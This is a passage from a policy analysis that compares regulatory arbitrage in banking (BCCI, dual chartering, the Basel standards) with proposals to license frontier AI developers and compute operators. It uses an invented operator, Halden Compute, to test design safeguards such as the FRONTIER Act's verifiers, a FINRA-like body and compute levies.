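Congress could prevent much of this by preempting state law on the subject. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that circulated in the U.S. House of Representatives in June, would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States would keep their laws of general application and their rules that apply once a model is in use.

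The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would restrict states more narrowly, with no end date. It would stop them from imposing new obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. The audit category includes any requirement that a developer get a certificate or other approval before training a model, if the requirement concerns catastrophic risks. States could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI.

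Neither text mentions operator licenses, so how they would apply to Halden is open to interpretation. A state license covering fire safety and physical security at every large data center would probably survive both, because it would not single out AI development. A license requiring safety tests on each model would conflict with both if Halden trained models itself. If Halden only rented out chips, it would not count as a developer under the FRONTIER Act, and the state license might survive. The Act's definition of a developer includes any entity that owns a model, so Halden might change which government's rules applied by moving its models into or out of the subsidiary that ran the data center.

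Khan raised two objections to OpenAI's proposal for preemption that also apply here. Vague boundaries lead to years of litigation, and a federal law that displaces state rules before its own are ready leaves a period with no rules in force. The second objection applies to the FRONTIER Act. Its bar on state laws has no delayed start, but developers that already met its size test would have up to a year to publish their safety frameworks. The largest would have up to a year to hire an outside verifier after Commerce licensed one with room for new clients.

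The bill would give the states some role. A state attorney general could opt in to receive safety reports and could sue developers that broke the federal rules. Unlike under dual chartering, a lenient state attorney general could not shelter a developer, because the federal Attorney General could still sue.

### Choosing a private overseer

A single federal rulebook would not end the choice of overseer, because the FRONTIER Act would have the largest developers choose theirs from a list. This is the closest current parallel in AI policy to the dual banking system. The overseers would be independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government licenses to check developers against safety goals. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who favors a version of it, has likened it to bank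 supervision, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

Under the FRONTIER Act the process would work as follows:

1. Commerce licenses a verifier after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that its plan for assessing developers is adequate.
2. A very large developer retains one of the licensed verifiers and gives it access to records, staff and systems.
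3. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report on the developer's safety measures to Commerce and the developer at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then gives its opinion of the fixes.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can issue an emergency order.

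Several states have considered the model. Connecticut enacted a pilot this year in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court. Virginia ordered a study. A California bill, SB 813, would have shielded certified developers from injury lawsuits, but it failed this session. If several states licensed verifiers, a developer could shop among states as well as verifiers, unless Congress preempted state rules on auditing.

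#### The case against competing verifiers

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay the organizations that judge them. A verifier that demanded expensive changes could lose the client to one that did not. Bank regulators faced a similar risk, because banks could choose which agency would collect their assessments, but a verifier would have fewer other clients. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If five verifiers served one each, a verifier that lost its client would lose all its income, whereas Washington Mutual supplied at most 15 percent of the OTS's income.

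Verifiers would not bear the losses either. The FRONTIER Act would protect a licensed verifier from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by its own willful misconduct. The losses would fall on others, as in the harmful version of Weinberg's model.

The bill also has no rules on switching verifiers. A developer could change verifiers after a critical report, and no provision like section 612 would let the old verifier or Commerce block the change. Commerce would have the reports that the old verifier had filed, and the new verifier could ask the developer for copies. But a concern that the old verifier had not yet put in writing could disappear, much as the OCC's draft order against Colonial did.

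#### The case for them

Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* predicts instead that competition among verifiers would produce a "race to the top" in testing methods, because the government would set the required outcomes and leave verifiers to find better ways of checking them. Fathom is a nonprofit that promotes the model and takes no money from AI companies. There is room for improvement, since present tests often use a handful of prompts, while real failures can emerge over hundreds of exchanges. Whether verifiers would compete on the quality of their tests depends on what their customers want. A developer that needs to convince insurers or cautious buyers may pay for a strict verifier, but one that only needs a certificate has reason to want an easy one. Fathom acknowledges that industry demand for independent testing is still not strong.

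The main safeguard is that a lenient verifier could lose its licence. Commerce would have to revoke it if the verifier departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence, or had verified models that turned out not to be acceptably safe. The June draft made no exception to this last rule. The FRONTIER Act adds one for a verifier that identified the problem in a report and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored, which gives verifiers a good reason to report problems in writing.

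The threat of closure deters careless verifiers only if Commerce can detect their carelessness. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could look as good as a careful one for years, just as banks with risky loans looked sound before 2008. Commerce could help by ordering extra assessments to check a verifier's findings. But with only a few verifiers in business, it might hesitate to close one and leave a major developer without an overseer. The bill would require the GAO to report every year on the number of verifiers and any threats to their independence.

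The White House accord is an early trial with fewer safeguards. Each of the six companies is hiring its own auditor under a voluntary pledge, and no federal agency licenses such auditors or can put them out of business.

### One body that every developer must join

Some proposals would remove the choice of regulator. Thomas wants Congress to create a single body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American securities firms, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Every company with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations would have to join, so none could switch to a more lenient regulator. Independent governors would outnumber industry ones on the board, and a government agency could veto the body's rules or write its own. Google and its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, have backed the idea,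 and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop a similar plan.

Thomas also addresses the fee problem by proposing to fund the body through a levy on compute providers, who would pass the cost on to their customers. This would dilute the influence of any one developer, and the law would set a minimum and maximum rate as a share of spending on compute. A developer could not cut the body's budget by leaving, as Citigroup and Capital One cut the OTS's budget when they left. The largest cloud companies would still supply most of the money, and one of them, Google, is also a developer, but none of them could negotiate its rate.

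A regulator with a monopoly can also be lenient. The Federal Reserve rated bank holding companies generously before the failures of 2023, although they had little opportunity to escape its supervision. Thomas expects members to want strict enforcement against their competitors, since each rule burdens some companies more than others. That argument is weaker for rules that burden all members about equally, which they might prefer to see enforced gently. Thomas would also let the government agency act if the body did not. Because existing members have an incentive to draw the membership boundary in their own favor, Thomas would have the agency set the threshold and let it designate companies that had plainly arranged their affairs to stay outside.

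Alternatively, Khan suggests that because there are so few developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. A government assessor would not depend on developers for business, but it would need technical staff and access to models that agencies now lack.

All of these designs are for companies that build models. Under Thomas's plan, an operator like Halden that trained no models itself would pay the levy without being a member, and the body would have no general authority to inspect the operator's buildings.

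## Foreign licences in banking and in AI computing

A federal licence for data centers in the United States would not cover chips that the same company ran in another country, even if no state could undercut that licence. Banks can also seek licences abroad, and some governments have offered much lighter supervision than any American state. The best-known case is the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which had branches in more than 70 countries and no supervisor responsible for all of them when regulators seized it in July 1991.

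### BCCI and its missing supervisor

BCCI's holding company was incorporated in Luxembourg. It owned two main banks, one in Luxembourg and one in the Cayman Islands, but managers ran most of the business from London. Each bank had a different auditor. *The Regulators*, a chapter of a 1992 Senate report on BCCI, explains why each government left supervision of the whole group to others.

| Country | BCCI's connection to it | Why it did not supervise the whole |
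|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | Holding company and one main bank | BCCI did no banking there |
| Cayman Islands | The other main bank | The islands did not regulate the banks they licensed |
| United Kingdom | Operational headquarters | The Bank of England treated BCCI as a foreign bank |
| United States | Branches with state licences | The Federal Reserve had no authority over those branches |

In 1985 Luxembourg told BCCI's other regulators that it could not act as lead supervisor, and suggested that BCCI incorporate separately in Britain so that the Bank of England could take over. According to GAO's *International Banking* (1994), Luxembourg's supervisor later testified that 98 percent of the BCCI group's activities fell outside its jurisdiction. No regulator took the lead role, but in 1987 several supervisors formed a "College of Regulators" to share information, and it first met in June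 1988. A British parliamentary committee concluded that such a group could spread information but could not replace a lead regulator.

In the 1970s, John Heimann, then New York's banking regulator, stopped a buyer backed by BCCI from acquiring a New York bank because BCCI had no central regulator and no consolidated accounts. He later became Comptroller of the Currency. *The Regulators* quotes his testimony that people who want to manipulate banks find it easiest to operate "between different supervisory regimes." He said this had once happened within the United States, where some owners of both state and national banks moved assets between them to improve examination results. The agencies stopped it by coordinating their examinations.

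BCCI's choice of Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands was lawful arbitrage, but much of what the structure concealed was criminal. BCCI secretly controlled American banks after assuring the Federal Reserve that it did not. The liquidators, quoted in *BCCI's Criminality*, another chapter of the Senate report, also found that the group appeared to have conducted its affairs "as a single entity," despite its division into separate companies.

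A lead supervisor would have seen more, but might still have delayed. In the spring of 1990 the auditor Price Waterhouse told the Bank of England about large loan losses and evidence of fraud at BCCI. The Bank of England kept this secret from depositors, and the government of Abu Dhabi, which together with the ruling family owned most of BCCI, agreed to guarantee the losses. The Bank of England also let BCCI move its headquarters and records to Abu Dhabi, beyond the reach of British and American investigators. The Bank of England was still considering a plan to split BCCI into three banks in three jurisdictions when Price Waterhouse reported in June 1991 that nobody could tell how far the frauds went. By then the Manhattan district attorney, Robert Morgenthau, was also close to indicting BCCI. Regulators closed it on July 5. The Bank of England's reluctance resembles the OTS's with Washington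 Mutual, although the Bank of England had no large fee payer to protect.

### The international response

Consolidated supervision, in which one supervisor oversees a whole corporate group, including its foreign units, should have covered BCCI. The Basle Committee (now spelled Basel), a forum of central bankers and bank supervisors from rich countries, had already endorsed it in 1983. GAO concluded that the guidance was adequate and that governments had failed to apply it.

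After the closure, the committee restated its principles more firmly. The Basle Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) has four parts:

1. A home supervisor that can actually perform consolidated supervision should oversee every international bank. It must receive and verify information on the bank's worldwide business, and be able to block corporate structures that hinder supervision.
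2. A bank needs consent from both its home supervisor and the host country's supervisor before it opens a foreign office.
3. Home supervisors must be able to gather information from their banks' foreign offices.
4. A host country that finds any of these standards unmet can restrict the bank or keep it out.

The second standard addresses the way each government had left the supervision of BCCI to another. Before consenting, both supervisors must consider whether the usual division of duties suits the bank. If either thinks it does not, that supervisor must start talks about who should take the lead. A supervisor that does nothing accepts its usual duties by default, so Luxembourg could not have remained the home supervisor in name only while waiting for another country to take the lead.

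As an exception, the standards let a host country admit a bank without adequate home supervision if the host agreed to supervise the local offices itself. The committee had no legal power over its members or over other countries, so it had to rely on persuasion. Officials told GAO that at least one "other BCCI" was still doing international business and that supervisors had agreed to limit its expansion. A law journal article, *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), argued that the standards did not significantly improve regulation and left gaps that banks could use. The Basle Committee (1996) later published 29 recommendations to deal with problems that supervisors had met in applying the standards.

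#### The American law

Congress passed the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act in December 1991. Until then, a foreign bank could get a licence for an American branch from a state or from the OCC without the Federal Reserve's approval, and state-licensed offices held the vast majority of foreign banks' branch and agency assets. A representative office, which does not take deposits, also needed no federal approval.

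The act kept the choice between state and federal licences but required foreign banks to get the Federal Reserve's approval for any new branch under either licence. Before approving a branch, the Federal Reserve must find that the bank's home supervisor exercises comprehensive, consolidated supervision and that the bank has supplied enough information. It can also examine foreign banks' offices and close state-licensed ones if home supervision is inadequate. The act generally limits state-licensed branches to activities open to federal ones.

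The act was stricter on home supervision than the Basel standards, which gave host countries more discretion. But the Federal Reserve's rule for applying it listed five factors, such as whether the home supervisor receives worldwide financial reports, and described them as indications, not requirements. Much therefore depends on how the Federal Reserve judges a foreign supervisor it does not control.

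### Whether banks move toward lighter rules

BCCI was an extreme case, but economists have looked for the same pattern among ordinary banks. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, tracked the loans, securities and other assets that banks from 26 mostly rich countries held in 120 countries from 1996 to 2007. These holdings grew about 2.9 percent a year on average, and the study compared the growth for each pair of countries with survey data on each country's bank rules. It controlled for distance, language, economic conditions and fixed differences between countries.

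Bank money tended to flow from stricter to more lenient countries:

- Holdings in the country with the fewest limits on banks' activities grew about 2.25 percentage points a year faster than holdings in the country with the most.
- When a bank's home country had stricter capital rules by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, its foreign holdings grew about 1 point faster. Equally strict rules in the receiving country slowed growth by about 0.8 points.
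- Stronger supervisory powers had similar effects, adding about 1.3 points when they were at home and subtracting about 1.2 when they were in the receiving country.

Light rules attracted money much more strongly in advanced economies with secure property rights and strong protection for creditors. Governments that offered little besides light rules did not attract much money.

These effects are large compared with average growth, but they do not establish that regulation was the cause. Governments may change their rules because money is flowing in or out. Houston and colleagues tried to rule this out with instruments such as a country's latitude and income inequality, but these might affect bank lending in other ways too. Their data end before the worst of the financial crisis.

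The flows also do not all escape supervision. *Foreign Investment, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Risk of US Banking Organizations* points out that a foreign subsidiary is a separate company under the host country's rules, whereas a foreign branch and direct cross-border lending stay under home rules. Houston and colleagues' totals combine all three, so they could grow through branch lending that remains under home rules.

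#### Risk taken abroad

A strict home country might also lead its banks to take risks elsewhere. Ongena, Popov and Udell (2013), in *When the cat's away the mice will play*, studied business lending by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 1,976 localities across 16 countries. Banks applied lower lending standards abroad when their home country restricted their activities more tightly and, to a lesser degree, when it required more capital. The effects were stronger where home supervision was less efficient, which suggests that strict rules push risk abroad mainly when home supervisors monitor foreign lending poorly.

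But banks also applied lower standards abroad when their home country had lower barriers to new banks, which is a form of light regulation, possibly because competition cut their profits at home and sent them looking for higher returns. An earlier draft, *Bank Risk-Taking Abroad* (Ongena, Popov and Udell, 2011), had reached nearly the opposite overall conclusion, that lax home rules went with lending to riskier firms abroad. It used fewer banks and countries, and it could not match each firm to its bank, so it compared towns in the same country that were served by banks from different home countries. A result that changes this much between versions is weak support for any simple rule about strictness.

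Bank takeovers go in the same direction as bank flows. Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, examined 916 cross-border deals from 1995 to 2012 and found that buyers tended to come from countries with stronger regulation than their targets. In a 2013 draft, *Government Regulation and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, they found no sign that the deals increased the banks' contribution to systemic risk, and called the arbitrage fairly benign. A well-supervised bank that buys a poorly supervised one may improve it.

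A home country's rules can also lead its banks to reduce their foreign business. In a conference presentation, Ichiue attributed about half of the fall in banks' foreign holdings relative to GDP between 2007 and 2013 to regulatory changes, with home-country rules mattering more than host-country rules. A government can therefore influence its own banks' foreign business if its rules cover that business.

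### Where AI computing is and who runs it

Most AI computing capacity is in a few countries. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 percent. Gomes also reports that, by a separate count, public cloud companies offered GPUs, the chips used for most AI work, in only 30 countries.

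Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public reports of 775 existing and planned data center projects, worth $360 billion, in 123 countries outside the United States, and recorded who operated each one. They used investment value as a rough measure of computing capacity.

| Operator of non-US projects | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of value, AI projects |
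|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran about half of this capacity by value, mostly at a few large sites. Richardson and colleagues argue that the US government could claim authority over those companies wherever they operate, because international law lets a state regulate its own nationals abroad. An estimated 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is on American soil. Adding 48 percent of the other 46 percent, they calculate that the United States could claim authority over about 76 percent of the total.

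That figure could be too low or too high. It counts every unknown operator as non-American. If American companies made up the same share of the unknown operators as of the known ones, about 75 percent by value, the total would be closer to 88 percent. But Chinese projects are probably underreported, and including the missing ones would lower the total. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, and many of the projects were only plans.

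A legal claim also does not guarantee control. The host government can claim authority over the same building, and the outcome depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and any agreement between the two countries. The United States has no such claim on a site that a local company runs for local customers. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa.

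### Three ways to use a foreign licence

An operator could build abroad, get a licence through a foreign subsidiary, or send its work to a foreign site. These options differ greatly in speed, though policy debates often call all of them "moving compute abroad". The times below are rough estimates.

| Move | What has to change | Likely time | Banking parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building abroad | Land, power, construction, chips | Years | Opening a full banking business in a new country |
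| Licensing through a foreign subsidiary | Company papers, contracts, lenders' consent | Weeks to months | BCCI's incorporation in Luxembourg |
| Sending workloads abroad | Data and a rental contract | Hours to days, if chips are free | Lending from a foreign office |

#### Building abroad

Construction is slow everywhere and can easily be slower abroad. Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious setbacks, such as delays and cancellations, at 12 percent of all projects and 30 percent of those in Malaysia. The common causes were local politics or regulation and shortages of money, energy, skilled workers or chips. Halden Compute, the invented operator, would save no time by moving abroad to avoid an extra month of inspections if the power connection there took six months longer.

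The United States also has influence over foreign sites through the chips they use. In every AI project where Richardson and colleagues could identify the GPUs, an American company had designed them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but a later administration could try again. An operator that built abroad to avoid an American licence would still need American permission to export chips to some countries.

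#### Licensing through a foreign subsidiary

Halden could also transfer ownership of its servers to a subsidiary incorporated abroad without moving them. This would not avoid American licensing if the law covered every large site on American soil, unless the United States accepted the foreign government's licence in place of its own. The transfer would matter more for Halden's foreign sites. If the American licence covered American companies, a foreign subsidiary might fall outside it, as a bank's foreign subsidiary can fall outside home-country rules.

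In an arrangement like BCCI's, Halden could get its licence in one country, put its chips in a second and run the business from a third. The country with the chips might leave supervision to the licensing country, which might have no staff able to inspect a site overseas. A data centre is easier to find than a network of bank accounts, so the country with the chips would have less excuse for failing to supervise Halden than the Bank of England had with BCCI.

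#### Sending workloads abroad

A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, takes up roughly 12 terabytes when saved with everything needed to resume training. Copying that over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes under three hours. Finding a free cluster is harder, because a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips working together. Serving a finished model to users is easier to spread across several smaller sites.

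Companies that cannot buy certain chips can still rent them in foreign data centers, because American export controls mainly restrict the sale and shipment of chips. In August 2024 Reuters reported, citing public tender documents, that state-linked institutions in China were using cloud services from Amazon and its rivals to access restricted American chips. This was arbitrage, since the renting was generally lawful. Gomes describes a case of evasion, in which a network used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The smuggled chips were worth less than 1 percent of the cost of Halden's sites and chips.

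The federal government has tried to regulate the rental of computing power to foreign customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed Commerce to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those training highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled chips, and sent it to the Senate.

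A rule on American cloud companies would still not cover a local provider in the same foreign city. Chip controls could cover that provider by attaching conditions to its purchases, but only if someone later checked who was using the chips. A developer that sends its own model abroad may face a separate barrier, since the Commerce Department has applied export controls to models.

### Whether strict rules would drive compute abroad

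Companies and researchers have both warned that strict rules would push AI activity elsewhere, but they mean different things. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which was then in draft. He was threatening to withdraw a product from a market. OpenAI kept selling its products there, so the warning is better evidence of how companies lobby than of where they move.

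Heim and colleagues make a more careful argument about computing. They propose customer checks like those in Egan and Heim's proposal, with cloud companies also verifying what the chips are used for. They say the plan's success "hinges on its multilateral adoption", because AI activity could otherwise move to places with less oversight. They support regulation, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. But their claim is a prediction that isn't based on data about companies that have already moved.

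Gomes, an adviser to a regional government in Brazil, argues that restricting access can make AI less safe by pushing users toward smugglers, offshore providers and models they can run unsupervised. The smuggling and cloud rentals fit this argument, but they involve people whom the law barred from getting chips. A licensed operator could stay at home and comply, so it would have less reason to leave. The evidence from export controls therefore applies better to an operator or customer refused a licence.

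In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that the fear of regulation driving investment away is overstated. Investment flows toward regulated markets, on this view, because clear rules reduce uncertainty. Abiri also cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. Houston and colleagues partly support this argument, since they found that light bank rules attracted much more money where legal protections were strong. An operator spending $20 billion on a site would want enforceable contracts and secure property at least as much as a bank does.

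But environmental rules mostly affect factories, which are about as hard to move as data centers. Abiri's comparison is therefore persuasive about building data centers, but much less so about a training run that a developer can copy overnight. The concentration of AI computing in the United States also doesn't prove that operators ignore regulation when choosing a location, because American rules on AI are light. No country has yet imposed a strict operator licence, so nobody has observed how many operators would leave.

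The EU's AI Act offers a partial test, because it was designed to make moving less useful. It covers AI systems sold in the EU, and those whose output people use there, even if the company trains and runs them elsewhere. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) describe lawful ways companies might still avoid the Act, including keeping their systems at a distance from the EU market, but they found little documentation of companies doing so. They wrote before most of the law applied, and a company that quietly kept a product out of Europe would leave little evidence.

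Compliance costs, like licence fees, are probably too small to make a large operator relocate. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 to bring one AI system into compliance with the act. Being refused a licence would matter far more, so the customers most likely to send work abroad would be those whose projects licensing was meant to stop, much as Colonial Bank left the OCC when an order was coming. Even if very little computing business moved abroad, a government could lose sight of the most dangerous training run.

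## Design choices that would limit competition in laxity

A government that licensed compute operators could borrow safeguards that bank regulators adopted after expensive failures, along with a few from aviation and export control. No government has used any of them to license compute operators, so the evidence comes from other industries, and applying it to compute is inference.

An expanded version of the Halden Compute example gives a way to test them. Halden still has its 300-megawatt site in State A and its 200-megawatt site in State B, and it now owns a third site in Country C through a local subsidiary. Suppose the law starts out very loose. Any American site above 100 megawatts needs a licence, but Halden can get one for all its American sites from the federal government or from any state where it has incorporated a company. Country C licenses anyone who applies. Halden then has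 seven ways to avoid a strict inspector:

- Paper moves: it forms a company in State B to license the State A site, or splits a site among several companies to stay under the threshold.
- Building in State B: it puts its next site where officials accept the operator's own report.
- Early exit: it changes licensor after inspectors find a flaw but before they issue an order.
- Soft treatment: it stays put, and its licensor overlooks flaws to keep it happy.
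- Foreign site: it sends a customer's training run to Country C.
- Foreign sale: it sells the Country C site to a local company and rents the chips back.
- Running unlicensed: it operates without a licence and pays the fine.

### One national licensor or a federal minimum

Burns wanted fewer bank supervisors because he thought banks could play them off against one another. A single national licensor would prevent that within the United States, since Halden would face the same agency wherever it built. The evidence from banking is mixed. Thrifts got stricter supervision when Congress moved them from the OTS to the OCC, but Britain had a single regulator and still had a banking crisis.

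A single licensor would also concentrate political power. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas concludes that any federal supervisor of AI will follow the party in power, wherever Congress puts it.

In the milder version, federal law would set minimum licence requirements, the state where a site stands would issue the licence, and that state could set stricter requirements. Halden could therefore not switch licensors for an existing site, but it could still favor State B for its next one. A federal minimum would not make inspections equally strict across states. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that regulators can apply identical rules inconsistently because their institutions and incentives differ.

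The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would instead set a maximum for AI developers by barring states from adding certain safety duties of their own. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft that preceded it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that draft harmful on balance as written because it would displace so many state laws.

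A minimum can also go out of date. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold of 10^26 training operations that defines a frontier model, but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so dangerous models could fall below the threshold until Congress changed it. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) used 10^24 operations, a hundredth as many, as their example of a licensing threshold, and expected regulators to adjust it as algorithms improved.

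### No change of licensor while findings are open

Colonial Bank left the OCC while an order was still in draft, and section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act still does not apply until an order is in force. A rule for compute operators should apply earlier, from the time an inspector notifies the operator of a serious flaw. If the operator later moved, the new licensor would take over its rating, its file and any deadlines for repairs. The evidence for such a rule is that some banks escaped federal orders by switching regulators, and Rezende's finding that banks got better ratings after switching.

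If findings can block a move, an operator with a good reason to leave might be stuck with a hostile licensor, and an inspector who resented the move could keep finding new flaws. A time limit would reduce this risk. For example, a finding could stop blocking a move if the licensor had not issued an order within 90 days.

For compute, the rule could fail because it restricts a licence holder, and Halden could sell the site to a new company with a clean record. Two provisions of the FRONTIER Act suggest a remedy. A privately held large developer would have to name everyone who has owned 5 percent or more of it in the past five years, and update the filing whenever a frontier model changed hands. An emergency order against a model would also cover modified versions of it and later models trained substantially on its outputs. An operator licence could similarly keep an open finding attached to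 the building and the chips through any sale.

Section 612 also does nothing about applicants that are refused by one licensor and then apply to another. Groups of countries that jointly control exports of weapons technology have a "no undercut" policy, which Trager and colleagues describe as a way to stop buyers from shopping around for a willing exporter. State licensors could agree to consult any licensor that has refused an operator before licensing that operator themselves.

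### Funding that does not follow the operator

The OTS depended heavily on Washington Mutual for fees, and many states depended even more on one bank. In almost half the states, a single bank held at least a quarter of the assets on which the state based its fees, according to the OCC's *Reforming the Funding of Bank Supervision* (2001). Competition over fees also favored the banks whose departure would reduce a regulator's revenue most. Blair and Kushmeider report that after conversions in the mid-1990s the OCC set out to cut costs, particularly for its largest banks, and that its 2002 schedule raised fees by at least 64 percent for banks with $2 million or less in assets.

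Fees can also fall short when supervisors need money most. As banks failed around 1990, the OCC had fewer banks to charge and more problems to handle, so it raised its rates by 14 percent in 1989, 11 percent in 1991 and 30 percent in 1992. These increases gave healthy national banks a reason to switch to state charters.

The OCC proposed in 2001 that the FDIC's insurance funds pay for all bank supervision:

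1. The OCC, the states and the FDIC would agree on a formula. It would start from current budgets and take account of how many banks each agency supervised, their total assets, their condition and their growth.
2. Each agency would then get at least what it had spent the year before, unless changes in those factors justified adjusting the baseline.
3. Total payments could not exceed the funds' investment earnings from the previous year. If earnings fell short, the agencies would take proportional cuts.
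4. An agency could still charge its own banks extra to meet unusual demands.

The main fund held more than $31 billion. Its investments had earned an average of more than $1.6 billion a year, nearly 140 percent of what the OCC, the FDIC and the states together spent on supervision in 2000. The OCC stood to gain from the plan because its fees were higher than the states'. A later letter in American Banker, written from the OCC's side, said that critics who called the plan "unworkable" were really worried about the dual banking system, in which state banks enjoyed a federal subsidy.

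The plan had two other weaknesses. The formula counted banks and their assets, so an agency that attracted more banks could still expect a larger budget in time. The cap also made supervision budgets depend on interest rates. If the main fund had earned 1 percent, it would have produced about $310 million, roughly a quarter of what the agencies were spending.

Thomas's proposed levy on compute providers, with a minimum and maximum rate, avoids the second weakness because it depends on compute spending instead of investment returns. It would also collect money from foreign and open-weight models run on American infrastructure. Thomas would give the money to one national body. If several licensors shared it, each one's share should depend on the inspections it carries out and not on the megawatts it licenses. Otherwise, licensors would again profit from attracting operators.

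Even a perfect levy would not change the states' larger motive. State B wants construction jobs and tax revenue from Halden's next site, and neither goes through the licensor's budget. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) address a regulator's motives more directly in *Vigilant Incentives help Regulatory Markets*. They modeled a market of private AI regulators and recommended that governments always pay them, except when they miss unsafe behavior they should have detected. That only works if someone else finds what the regulator missed.

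### A second examiner with its own right of entry

The OTS repeatedly obstructed the FDIC's examiners at Washington Mutual, and its own favorable rating of the thrift helped it do so. A second examiner therefore needs a right to enter that does not depend on the first examiner's rating or consent. After Superior Bank, another thrift the OTS supervised, failed in 2001, the consulting firm Federal Financial Analytics argued that the FDIC should have faster authority to review troubled institutions.

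Federal examiners could visit Halden's State B site without notice, check it against the federal minimum and issue their own orders. State B would gain much less by accepting Halden's own report if a federal examiner could find the site's flaws a month later.

Operators would object to a second set of visits, but the delay would be small if the second examiner inspected sites already in operation and had no say over when they opened. Owners may also benefit from scrutiny. Bisetti (2017), in *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, studied banks after the Federal Reserve unexpectedly reduced its remote monitoring of them. Their market value fell by 7 percent relative to the book value of their equity, and they did more to manage their reported earnings. Bisetti's explanation is that supervisors' audits save shareholders some of the cost of watching managers. Halden's shareholders might value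 security inspections less, because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people.

A more serious drawback is that each extra inspector might leak or steal a model. Much of the checking could be done remotely, though. Heim and colleagues think that inspectors could probably use compute providers' existing records to distinguish a large training run from ordinary use and to see how much computing it took. But without access to a customer's code and data, inspectors could not tell from those records what data went into a model or whether its developer had run a particular safety test.

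The second examiner also needs a reason to be strict. The FDIC had its insurance fund at stake, but no agency would pay for the damage done by a stolen model. AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance for AI developers, under which insurers could lose their own money if they misjudged the risk. Extending this requirement to operators could create an examiner closer to the one in Weinberg's efficient case, who bears the losses from leniency. But insurers cap their payouts, so they would have little reason to worry about losses far above the cap.

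### Rotating or joint examinations

Banking regulators also have federal and state examiners take turns examining the same state bank. Ratings fell under the federal examiner and recovered most of that loss when the state's turn came, so using a strict examiner every other time corrects only part of the leniency.

Rotation would probably work less well for compute. A training run can start and finish within one examiner's turn, so Halden could schedule a sensitive customer for State B's year. Choosing the examiner at random shortly before each visit would prevent this, but it would require keeping two full staffs ready.

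In a joint examination, both agencies visit at once, which takes less of the operator's time. But they have to agree on one report, and the stricter agency may give way. A single report would also omit the disagreements that let researchers discover how lenient state bank examiners were. Each agency should therefore record its own rating before the two confer.

Peer review is a cheaper alternative. Trager and colleagues point to the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, organizes reviews among the bodies that test products against those standards, and forbids countries to repeat one another's tests. But reviewers may go easy on colleagues they expect to review them next year, so peer review suits industries where everyone wants the tests to be good.

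### A licence tied to the activity and covering the whole group

BCCI spread its companies across countries, and no government supervised the whole group. When Countrywide's bank changed its charter, its parent company also got a more lenient supervisor. Licensing companies by where they incorporate would encourage both moves. A regulator could instead license a company for what it does, wherever it incorporates, and count everything it controls.

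Trager and colleagues sketch such a system, with separate licences for frontier models, the firms that train them and the operators of data centers above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips. An operator would have to refuse service to unlicensed firms and projects, account for the chips it bought, protect models from theft and report customers who trained frontier models. A developer that lost its licence could not then rent from a different operator, as it could if only data centers were licensed.

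Heim and colleagues also considered operators that divide a cluster to stay under a size limit. Regulators could account for the distance between chips and the speed of their connections, so Halden's four 75-megawatt buildings would count as one site. Heim and colleagues add that an AI company should not be able to avoid the rules by describing its use of its own chips as internal.

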